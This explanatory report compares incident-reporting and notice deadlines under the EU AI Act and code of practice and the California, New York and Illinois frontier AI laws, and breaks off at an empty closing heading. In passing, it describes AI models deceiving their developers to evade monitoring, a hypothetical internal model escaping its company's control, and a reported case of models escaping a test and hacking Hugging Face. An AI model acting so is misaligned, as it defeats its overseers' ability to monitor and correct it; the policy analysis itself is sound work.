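# Reporting deadlines in frontier AI laws: the EU, California, New York and Illinois

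## The four laws and the parts of a reporting deadline

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. Many of their rules require a company to tell a public authority or the public certain facts about a model by a certain time. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each adopted such a law since 2024. The EU's is the AI Act, which comes with a voluntary code of practice. The American ones are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) and Illinois's SB 315.

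The three American laws share most of their wording, but not their deadlines. California and New York use almost the same words to define a "critical safety incident", the event that a developer must report fastest. The definition covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", roughly a foreseeable risk of one incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the developer 15 days from discovery to report any of these. The final text of the RAISE Act, the New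 York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives 72 hours.

The reasons stated by the California and New York legislatures do not explain why New York's deadline is shorter. Both laws open with a finding that timely incident reporting is "essential". New York's finding even leaves out California's words about assessing and responding to the danger, and keeps only those about monitoring it.

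*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, credits the California law with inspiring the other two state laws, which share wording with it. New York's governor signed a first version of RAISE in December 2025, then secured an amendment that brought the text much closer to California's. Lawyers disagree about how uniform the result is. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes RAISE as one more separate state standard and its 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's. The statutes support Davis Wright Tremaine's view on who must report and about what, but Wiley is right that the deadlines differ. Illinois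 has since chosen 72 hours as well, so California is now the only one of the three states with a different deadline.

### Who has to report

| Law | Adopted | Who must report | Thresholds | Reporting duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024; code of practice July 2025 | Providers of systemic-risk models | Presumption above 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission; no revenue test | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
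| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Over 10^26 operations; "large" means revenue over $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; final text 27 March 2026 | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027 for incident, release and internal-use reports; 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |

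The operations in the table measure training compute, the total number of elementary calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers perform while a model learns from data. 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations, and a little under 12 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model whose training compute is between these two figures can therefore fall under the EU's rules but none of the American ones.

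Legislators like the measure because a company plans its computing before it starts, so it can usually tell in advance whether a law will apply to it. What a model will be able to do is harder to predict. But the threshold may become outdated as the technology changes, so California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider, among other things, how early a developer can know that the law applies to it and whether outsiders can check this.

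The state laws count the computing power used in the first training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes. A developer whose model initially used just under 10^26 operations can therefore pass the threshold months later by training the same model further.

Under the California and New York texts, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model above the computing threshold, or who has begun training one and intends to use that much computing. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory whose revenue first passes that mark in 2026 therefore becomes large on 1 January 2027, and a laboratory with little revenue of its own is large if its affiliates' revenue brings the total above the mark.

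Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model, and must report critical safety incidents. Only large ones must also add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report, publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Short accounts tend to leave out this distinction. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, for instance, describes the law as one for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The statute requires every frontier developer to report incidents, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* correctly says, though the penalty for a missed report applies only to large ones.

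New York adds a geographical limit, covering only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and both states must publish the names of developers that have filed. New York has already opened its registration portal, and The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it.

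The EU has no revenue test, and its classification leaves more room for judgement. The AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the 10^25 figure only creates a presumption that it does. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the official online text of the procedure, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk even though it meets the condition. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model that nobody has notified, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The state laws have no such power of designation, so whether they cover a developer depends only on whether it is above the threshold.

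### From when

Published summaries conflict on when the Illinois Act's requirements take effect. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 for the Act as a whole and 2028 only for frameworks and audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine agrees. A table in the National Law Review also lists 2028 for transparency reports and incident reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the Act, also gives 2028 for transparency reporting, and the Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

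Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027 under its last section. The duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028, and the audit requirement also has its own later start date. The provisions on transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incidents have no later date, so they take effect with the Act.

A large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois will not require a framework until 2028. For a year, that part of the Illinois report could contain little, at least for a company that has not already written a framework for California. This may be why some readers took the later date to apply.

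In the EU, the duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could demand information or order a recall only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

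Legislators in the EU and the US revisited their AI rules in 2026 but did not move the deadlines covered here. The EU passed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's online text of the AI Act, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, marks the passages that the package added or changed. Article 52, which sets the two-week notice deadline for new systemic-risk models, has no such mark.

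In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, after its own models had escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The governor's deadline for signing the year's bills passed on 30 September, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Two of the bills he signed dealt with AI safety checks, but CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes standards and a register for auditors, not new reporting times. In November, The Paypers still gave California's limit as 15 days. That limit may change, as the state published wide-ranging recommendations for further AI safety legislation on 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

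### What the EU code adds

Unlike the four laws, the EU code of practice is voluntary. A provider that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show compliance some other way.

The two-week notice is in the EU's AI Act itself and binds every provider of a systemic-risk model. Many of the more exact deadlines appear only in the code, including the two days signatories have to report an incident affecting critical infrastructure. For a company that has not signed the code, these deadlines are at most a guide to what the Commission is likely to regard as prompt.

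Most of the large developers signed. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident deadlines, and Meta declined to sign.

### The five parts of a deadline

To comply with a 72-hour reporting deadline, a company needs to know which event starts the 72 hours and who should receive the report. A reporting deadline has five parts, which the following made-up case illustrates.

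Suppose a large frontier developer subject to New York law uses one of its frontier models inside the company. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its security staff read logs showing that the model deceived the company's monitoring systems to escape their control, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this.

The trigger is the event that creates the duty to report, here a critical safety incident. The starting rule sets when the count begins, which usually depends on what the developer knew. New York starts the count when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Here, the developer learns those facts from its logs on Monday morning. The length is 72 hours, so the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. The recipient is a new office within the state's Department of Financial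 Services. The sanction for missing the deadline is a civil penalty, which the attorney general has to seek in court.

Under California's law, the company would have until Tuesday 16 March to report the same discovery to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

The rule for when the clock starts can matter as much as the length of the deadline. If the company's lawyers argued until 9 a.m. on Friday about whether the event met the legal definition, and the 72 hours ran only from a formal determination, the report would not be due until the following Monday, a week after the staff read the logs. New York's "reasonable belief" wording is meant to prevent this.

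Some duties fit the pattern less neatly. The release of a model triggers a transparency report, but there is no period to measure afterward because the developer must publish it before or at release. The report's recipient is anyone who visits the company's website. Summaries of internal-use risk have no trigger in the ordinary sense. By default, they are due every three months, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

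### Four stages in the life of a model

The duties also apply at different stages of a model's life. During training, the developer's computers are still adjusting the model's weights. Internal use is the company's use of its own model, for example to write software or help with research. It can begin long before public release and continue long afterwards.

The state laws use "deploy" for releasing a model, which means making it available to a third party. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a company that lends a model to outside testers for evaluation has not released it. The EU's rules refer instead to placing a model on the market. The stage after release begins when the model is deployed or placed on the market.

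The EU's two-week notice can fall due during training. The three-monthly summaries cover internal use, while transparency reports are tied to a model's release, as are the Model Reports that signatories of the EU code send to the Commission's AI Office. The state laws can require incident reports before or after release. The incident in the example happened inside the company, and the reporting forms in all three states must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

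## Notices due before or during training

Of the four laws, only the EU's AI Act requires a developer to tell a regulator about a particular model during training, and often before training begins. New York and Illinois also require an early filing from large developers, but it registers the company rather than the training run. California requires neither type of filing.

### The wording of Article 52

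Article 52(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the Commission "without delay" once the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, and no later than two weeks after the condition is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.

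The condition for giving notice is less clear than the deadline. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. By that definition, a company would have to give notice of a very capable model even if it used little computing to build it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit the duty to two events until the Commission adopts further criteria: a model passing 10^25 training operations, or a large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. If a company retrains another firm's systemic-risk model using more than a third of the computing that went into the original, it becomes the provider of the resulting model and must give its own notice.

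The Act requires notice "without delay" and within two weeks at the latest, so a provider that has finished its calculation and checks cannot safely wait until the deadline.

The notice period can start when a model passes the threshold or when it becomes known that the model will pass it. A company can log the first event to the hour, but the second is harder to date, and Article 52 does not specify whose knowledge counts or how certain it must be.

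artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112*, a passage from the Act's preamble, bases the count from advance knowledge on the fact that companies plan their computing before training. Early notice lets the AI Office prepare for models that will soon be on the market, and lets providers start talking to it. The recital treats this as especially important for models that a company plans to release as open source, because it may be harder to apply the Act's requirements after release.

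The Commission's guidelines go further than the recital. Notice may be due once the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold, even if the provider does not yet know that it will. The Commission also wants providers to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider should give notice within the two weeks. If it is below, the provider should track its actual and expected computing during training and for the rest of the model's life, and give notice if the total later seems likely to pass the threshold.

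A company could object that a plan is not knowledge, because runs fail, budgets shrink, and a developer may stop early. Article 52 gives this objection some support because it refers to what "will" happen, not what is likely. But if a provider could wait for certainty, it could wait until the model reached the threshold, and the second starting point would almost never require earlier notice. A company that gives notice and then abandons its plan has also lost only the time it took to file, because the duties of a systemic-risk provider attach when the model actually meets the condition.

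### A worked example

Suppose a company plans a language model with 400 billion parameters, or weights. It will train the model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, over 90 days. For many large language models, the guidelines accept this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For this model:

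C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The guidelines also allow a company to calculate the number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. About 9,400 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would perform the same 3.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

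At a steady rate, the run uses 4 × 10^23 operations a day and passes 10^25 at the end of day 25. If training starts on 1 May 2027, the latest date for notice depends on when the company first knew:

| First knowledge | Count starts | Notice due at the latest |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate made two months before training | 1 March | 15 March, 47 days before training |
| Estimate made the day before training | 30 April | 14 May, day 14 of training |
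| No knowledge until the model passes 10^25 | 25 May | 8 June, day 39 of training |

It is hard to see how a company could honestly claim the June date, because nobody reserves thousands of chips for three months without working out what they will do. A company could more realistically choose between March and May, because the guidelines set no date for the estimate except that it should come before the run. It can therefore delay its notice by leaving the estimate until the last day, although its planners probably knew the answer much earlier.

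The three American states' laws would not apply to this run, because it uses only 36% of the computing that makes a model a frontier model under those laws. At the same daily rate, the run would have to last 250 days to reach that threshold.

### What the company has to count

The formula covers only the main training run, but the EU's threshold applies to cumulative compute. The Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning. They must also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

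Counting the compute used to generate private training data can put a model over the threshold. A company that plans a main run of 9 × 10^24 operations, and another 2 × 10^24 to generate such data, reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^25 and must give notice.

The guidelines leave out computing for safety tests and other evaluations, and for failed experiments that taught the staff something but added nothing to the model. They also leave out the computing that trained the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The annex to the guidelines expressly lists the parent's training among the items a provider need not count, so DLA Piper's blog, Technology's Legal Edge, appears to be wrong in telling companies that they must take the original model's computing into account for a distilled model.

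Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. The 400-billion-parameter model would be above the threshold even at 30% less than its estimate, or 2.5 × 10^25. But a company that estimates 8 × 10^24 could be within the margin and still exceed the threshold, at 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission therefore expects providers with estimates below the threshold to keep monitoring.

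Providers file the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* require them to use. The notice should state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The Commission therefore starts with the provider's own figure, which is difficult to check. Finding an undeclared run is even harder. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses both problems.

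The Commission set a notification deadline of 16 August 2025 for companies that had already finished, started or planned a training run when the duties took effect on 2 August.

### After the notice

A provider that thinks its model poses no systemic risk has to say why in the notice. The provider bears the burden of proof, and under the guidelines its arguments must manifestly call into question the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. Useful evidence includes benchmark results or, if the model does not exist yet, forecasts of them based on smaller models. The Commission also wants details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools.

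The Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of the notice, so a provider may have a better case for a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations in a year when its rivals use a hundred times more. A provider cannot make its case by citing safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. DLA Piper's lawyers add that it can be difficult to show that unexpected abilities will not emerge in the finished model. This is especially difficult for a provider that gives notice early, because it has to make its case before there is anything to test.

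A provider that submits arguments is still bound by the other duties from the moment its model meets the condition until it hears that the Commission has accepted its arguments. Article 52 sets no time limit for the Commission's decision. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send a draft decision and hear the provider's response. Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information it gave was seriously incomplete or wrong.

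The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if the provider has not given notice. If the model was below the threshold but the Commission finds its capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, the provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision. If the provider should have given notice and did not, its duties date back to when the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine it for failing to give notice. If the company in the example had not given notice and the Commission had designated its model on 1 December 2027, the company would have owed all the duties of a systemic-risk provider since 25 May.

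A provider whose model the Commission has designated based on its capabilities or impact can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 does not give this right to a provider whose arguments against the compute presumption have failed.

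The public learns much less than the Commission. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secret protection, but does not require it to publish the notices. Signatories of the code give a fuller account of a model's safety later, in the Model Report they send by the time of release.

### A model the developer may never sell

It is less clear whether a company must give notice of a model it is training only for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Read literally, this would excuse every model in training, including one the company plans to sell next month. The definition of a provider has the same problem, since it covers someone who both develops a model and places it on the market. If neither definition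 applied until release, nobody could owe notice during training, and the recital's remarks about planning would be pointless.

The Commission's guidelines quote the exclusion but do not apply it to the notice. The closest they come is in their transitional rules, where the Commission expected notice from companies that were training or planning a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". The European Commission's *General FAQ* similarly refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". On this reading, a developer gives notice before training if it plans to sell its model in the EU, but not if it is only doing research.

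This fits the purpose of the notice fairly well. According to the recital, the notice is meant to help the AI Office anticipate models coming to market, and a model that never leaves the laboratory will not reach the market.

Keeping a model inside the company does not always avoid the duty, however. The guidelines count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model used internally to handle customers' insurance claims would count. A model that only helps engineers build the next model is a harder case. Treating it as essential to the next product would mean that almost any commercial research counted, and the exclusion would cover little. Treating internal use as placing a model on the market is also open to challenge, because the Act defines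 making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use, and a company that uses its own model has arguably not supplied it to anyone.

The bigger weakness is that a company can postpone forming an intention. Suppose the company in the example trains its model as a research project and decides on 1 October 2027 to sell it in the EU. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify when the two weeks start in this case. Counting from the decision seems the most sensible reading, which would make notice due on 15 October. Training would have ended on 29 July, so the AI Office would learn of the model 11 weeks later, instead of nearly seven weeks before training began.

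The Commission itself may also not keep to this reading. The words about intention do not appear in the guidelines' main section on notification, and another answer in the FAQ tells providers to notify the Commission "when developing a model with systemic risk", without mentioning sale. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that plans a large run and has not ruled out an EU release would be wise to give notice, which does not commit it to a launch.

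### New York and Illinois register the company

None of the three state laws requires a company to give notice of a training run, even one far above 10^26 operations. But starting such a run can make the company a frontier developer and so bring it under the rules on incidents.

The disclosure statement that New York requires from large frontier developers comes closest to an early notice. Section 1428 of the RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), also requires these developers to pay a share of the regulator's costs.

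The statement gives the company's names, its main address and any offices in New York, and three contacts for questions from the authorities. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, as well as certain owners from the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially. The statement does not have to include a model's name or the size or start date of a training run, so starting a much larger run does not by itself require an update.

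New York could ask for more information without a new law. The statement must include any information that the new office in the Department of Financial Services requires, and the RAISE Act separately allows that office to consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. Either power could plausibly cover training plans.

The statement is required even to develop a frontier model, so a large company new to the field should file before it begins its first training run above the threshold. The New York State Senate's text defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, which makes sense only if a model can count as a frontier model before its training is finished. A company might still argue that it has no frontier model until its run passes 10^26 operations, because the text defines a frontier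 model as one that "was trained" with more than that number.

New York's Department of Financial Services wants large developers already in the field to register by 1 January 2027, the National Law Review reports. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that the state had just appointed Marc Gilman as the first full-time employee of the new office behind the portal, to help put the law into effect.

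A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes. A full year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file. The office can impose the penalty after a hearing, without asking the attorney general to sue. In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Vivek Mohan of the law firm Gibson Dunn predicts that the department will enforce the filing and fee rules vigorously because they are clear. A state spokeswoman declined to give Infobae details of how New York would pursue companies that do not register.

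Illinois's disclosure requirement starts on the same date. California has none, as the Cybersecurity Law Report points out.

Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* criticises New York's system because the state's research centre for testing AI models can study only what companies disclose publicly. Engadget expects the RAISE Act to leave this problem unsolved for unreleased models. Engadget is right about training runs, but the state will learn something about unreleased models that large developers already use internally, through confidential risk summaries rather than registration.

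### The federal reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly had a federal policy closer to the EU's. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful general-purpose models. The reports were to cover training plans, the ownership and protection of model weights, and safety test results. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, which the states later adopted, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

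In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed collecting this information every quarter, including about large runs that a company planned to begin within the next six months. Companies would have reported these runs before they started, as in the EU, but quarterly instead of within two weeks of knowing about them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule.

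## Reports due by the day of release

Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website no later than the moment it deploys a new frontier model. The same deadline applies when it deploys a substantially modified version of an older model. No American law now requires a developer to tell the public about a particular model before the day of its release.

Many developers already published similar documents, known as system cards or model cards, but some came late or not at all. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a week after telling the magazine that one was "forthcoming". OpenAI had published its card for Deep Research weeks after launching the product. Fortune (2025) also reported that xAI released Grok 4 without a card that July, although the company said it had tested the model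 internally. Two months later, California's governor signed SB 53, which made publication a legal duty with a deadline.

### What developers must publish

Every frontier developer must give its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output (such as text or images), intended uses and any general restrictions on use. This information could fit on one page, and none of it requires the developer to have tested the model for danger.

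Large frontier developers must add four summaries. The first covers the catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its safety framework, and the second covers their results. The third covers how far outside evaluators were involved, and the fourth covers anything else the developer did to meet its framework's requirements for that model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can satisfy the third item by saying so, unless its framework commits it to using them.

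A system card or model card that contains this information satisfies the duty, so most large developers can keep publishing the document they already produce. SB 53 does not prescribe a format, minimum length or list of tests. It encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice.

A developer may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a violation.

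The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which replaced the original text of RAISE, and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 repeat California's rule and both lists almost word for word. New York leaves out the sentence about best practice, which Illinois keeps. Illinois also requires large developers to provide their four summaries in a machine-readable format to make claims about models easier for others to check. From 2028, Illinois's annual outside audit will also cover the transparency report, because the auditor must check compliance with the whole section of the Act that requires it. The auditor can see the unredacted report.

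### No approval and no waiting period

A developer can publish its report at the same time as it releases the model. It does not have to send the state an advance copy, wait for anyone to read the report or obtain permission. The disclosure statements due in New York and Illinois do not have to mention the model.

Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. Any state check of the transparency report comes after release. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 secures only "disclosure of intent" when catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. The transparency report covers more than intent, because a large developer must also summarise the results of tests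 it has carried out. But the criticism is fair on verification, since nobody outside the company has to confirm those results before customers start using the model.

The original RAISE bill would have gone further by barring a large developer from releasing a model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or very large economic damage. A developer that published a full report on time could still have broken the law by releasing the model. Senate Bill 8828 repealed the original article and replaced it with transparency rules that contain no such ban.

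This fits a finding in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, that the most restrictive state proposals failed to gain support, while modest ones that match industry practice became law.

One argument for modest laws is that nobody yet knows how to write good technical standards for AI safety. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, attributes this view to the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength. The argument is weaker against the ban in the original RAISE bill, which did not need legislators to set technical standards because it would have left courts to decide what was unreasonable, much as they do in negligence cases. However, a developer would have had to guess before release how a judge would later assess a risk that experts dispute.

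All three states still have a weaker kind of ban, because large developers must comply with their own safety frameworks. The framework that xAI (2025) wrote for SB 53, for instance, sets two limits for release. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure. Releasing a model that fails either test could therefore break the law. But xAI chose these limits, and its framework allows for releases whose expected benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. xAI can also change the framework. A developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it could relax a limit just before a release and explain why four weeks later.

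### The EU's Model Report

Signatories of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) must prepare a much fuller document, the Model Report, but it goes to a regulator. They must give the AI Office access to it by the time they place a systemic-risk model on the market.

The provider must justify in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The provider must also include all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office receives this without redactions, except any that national security law requires. Under the code, signatories only have to publish a summary, and only "as necessary".

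Suppose a signatory releases a frontier model in the United States and the EU on Monday 7 June 2027, and no public holidays interrupt the following weeks:

| Document | Rule | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| State transparency report | Before or at deployment | 7 June |
| Model Report | By the time the provider places the model on the market | 7 June |
| Model Report, if the provider qualifies for a delay | Up to 15 business days later | 28 June |
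| Extra update that the provider confirms on 1 September | Within five business days | 8 September |
| First regular update, if nothing has prompted one earlier | At least every six months | 7 December |

The 15-day delay is available only if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report without delay. In the interim report, the provider must justify accepting the risks and explain how the model changes the wider risk landscape, for example through a new training technique that other companies might copy. The test results and samples can follow. The code does not define good faith or specify when the AI Office has to decide on it, so a provider that relies on the delay without asking the AI Office in advance is taking a risk.

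The delay is meant to help models reach the market on time. It applies to providing the report, while the general commitment is to create the report before release. On a strict reading, a provider must have finished its Model Report by 7 June even if it sends it on 28 June. But a provider with a finished report would seem to have little need for three more weeks, and the interim version makes most sense if the full one is still unfinished.

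A provider must update its report within a "reasonable amount of time" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a new way of using the model. If the provider changed the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before customers get the changed version. It must send any update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, so customers may have the changed version before the office sees the updated report.

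The six-monthly update applies only to a provider's most capable models on the market. The provider can skip it if the model has not changed since the last report, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model meets the code's test for being at least as safe as an earlier reference model.

The code does not give the AI Office a veto over release either. Signatories commit to deciding whether to proceed by judging the risks against acceptance criteria. This resembles the ban that New York dropped, except that each company sets its own criteria. A regulator that receives a long technical report on launch day is also unlikely to finish reading it before the public starts using the model.

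### What counts as deployment

Under the state laws, giving a third party access to a model counts as deployment if the access is "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The laws do not require payment, a minimum number of customers or public access, so giving one outside company access for its own use is enough.

Calling a limited release a preview does not postpone the transparency report. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, both went to selected customers in 2026. If both models are above the computing threshold, the companies had to publish their reports by the first day any of those customers could use the models for their own work.

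The exception for access given mainly for development or evaluation is harder to apply. Suppose a developer gives a new model to 40 banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 June. If the banks use the model to find flaws in their own software, the report is due by 1 March. If they test the model for the developer and send back their findings, the report is due by 1 June. If they do both, the deadline depends on the primary purpose, and the laws do not specify whose purpose counts or how to establish it. A long, paid contract under which the banks build the model into their daily operations would be hard to describe as evaluation. A free trial in which a customer decides whether to buy is less clear, since the customer is literally evaluating the model.

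Illinois also exempts access given mainly for "researching" the model. A university team that studies how the model behaves would clearly qualify. In California and New York, the team would have to argue that its study is a form of evaluation. None of the exemptions covers scientists who use the model to study something else, such as proteins.

In a staged release, the report may also be out of date by the time the public gets access. If the banks' use counts as deployment, the developer publishes its report in March. When millions of people gain access in June, the model is no longer new, so the law may not require another report unless the developer has substantially modified the model. The risk assessments in the March report may have assumed 40 vetted customers. The EU code handles this better, because a material change in how people use a model is a ground for updating the Model Report.

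Some developers also give different customers different versions of a model. According to its framework, xAI may give a model's full functionality only to trusted partners and government agencies, and may let some vetted users get answers to dangerous questions that the model would refuse to answer for others. The EU code requires a provider to describe each version and how its safeguards and risks differ. The state laws do not, so a developer could argue that one report covers every version. Others could respond that a version without the usual safeguards is substantially modified and so needs its own report.

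### A change that the developer considers minor

The state laws do not define "substantially modified", but they require a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides when a change is big enough to need a new report. In California and Illinois, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" this question, while New York requires a detailed description of how the developer "handles" it, which allows less generality.

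The xAI framework of 30 December 2025 states that it complies with SB 53, but contains no test for substantial modification. The closest passage is about sharing benchmark results "upon new major releases", and the framework does not define a major release. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold do not need a framework, so they may have no written test, although they must also report modified models.

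If a developer applies its own test and decides that a change is not substantial, it is unclear whether a court would have to accept that decision. The developer could argue that legislators left the decision to companies by telling them to write the test. But the wording of the reporting rule suggests otherwise, because it requires a report for any substantially modified version and does not add "as determined under the framework". The same subdivision expressly refers to the framework when it describes the risk assessments that a large developer must summarise, so the legislature could easily have done the same here. On this reading, a court can decide for itself whether a change was substantial, and the company's test is only evidence of whether its decision was reasonable. Even so, a large developer that ignores its own test has failed to comply with its framework.

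The hardest changes to classify are those that don't alter the model's weights. A company can make a model much more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, or by connecting it to new tools. The EU code lists both as reasons to update a Model Report. Under the state laws, a developer could argue that it has modified only the product around the model, not the model itself.

### Disputes since January 2026

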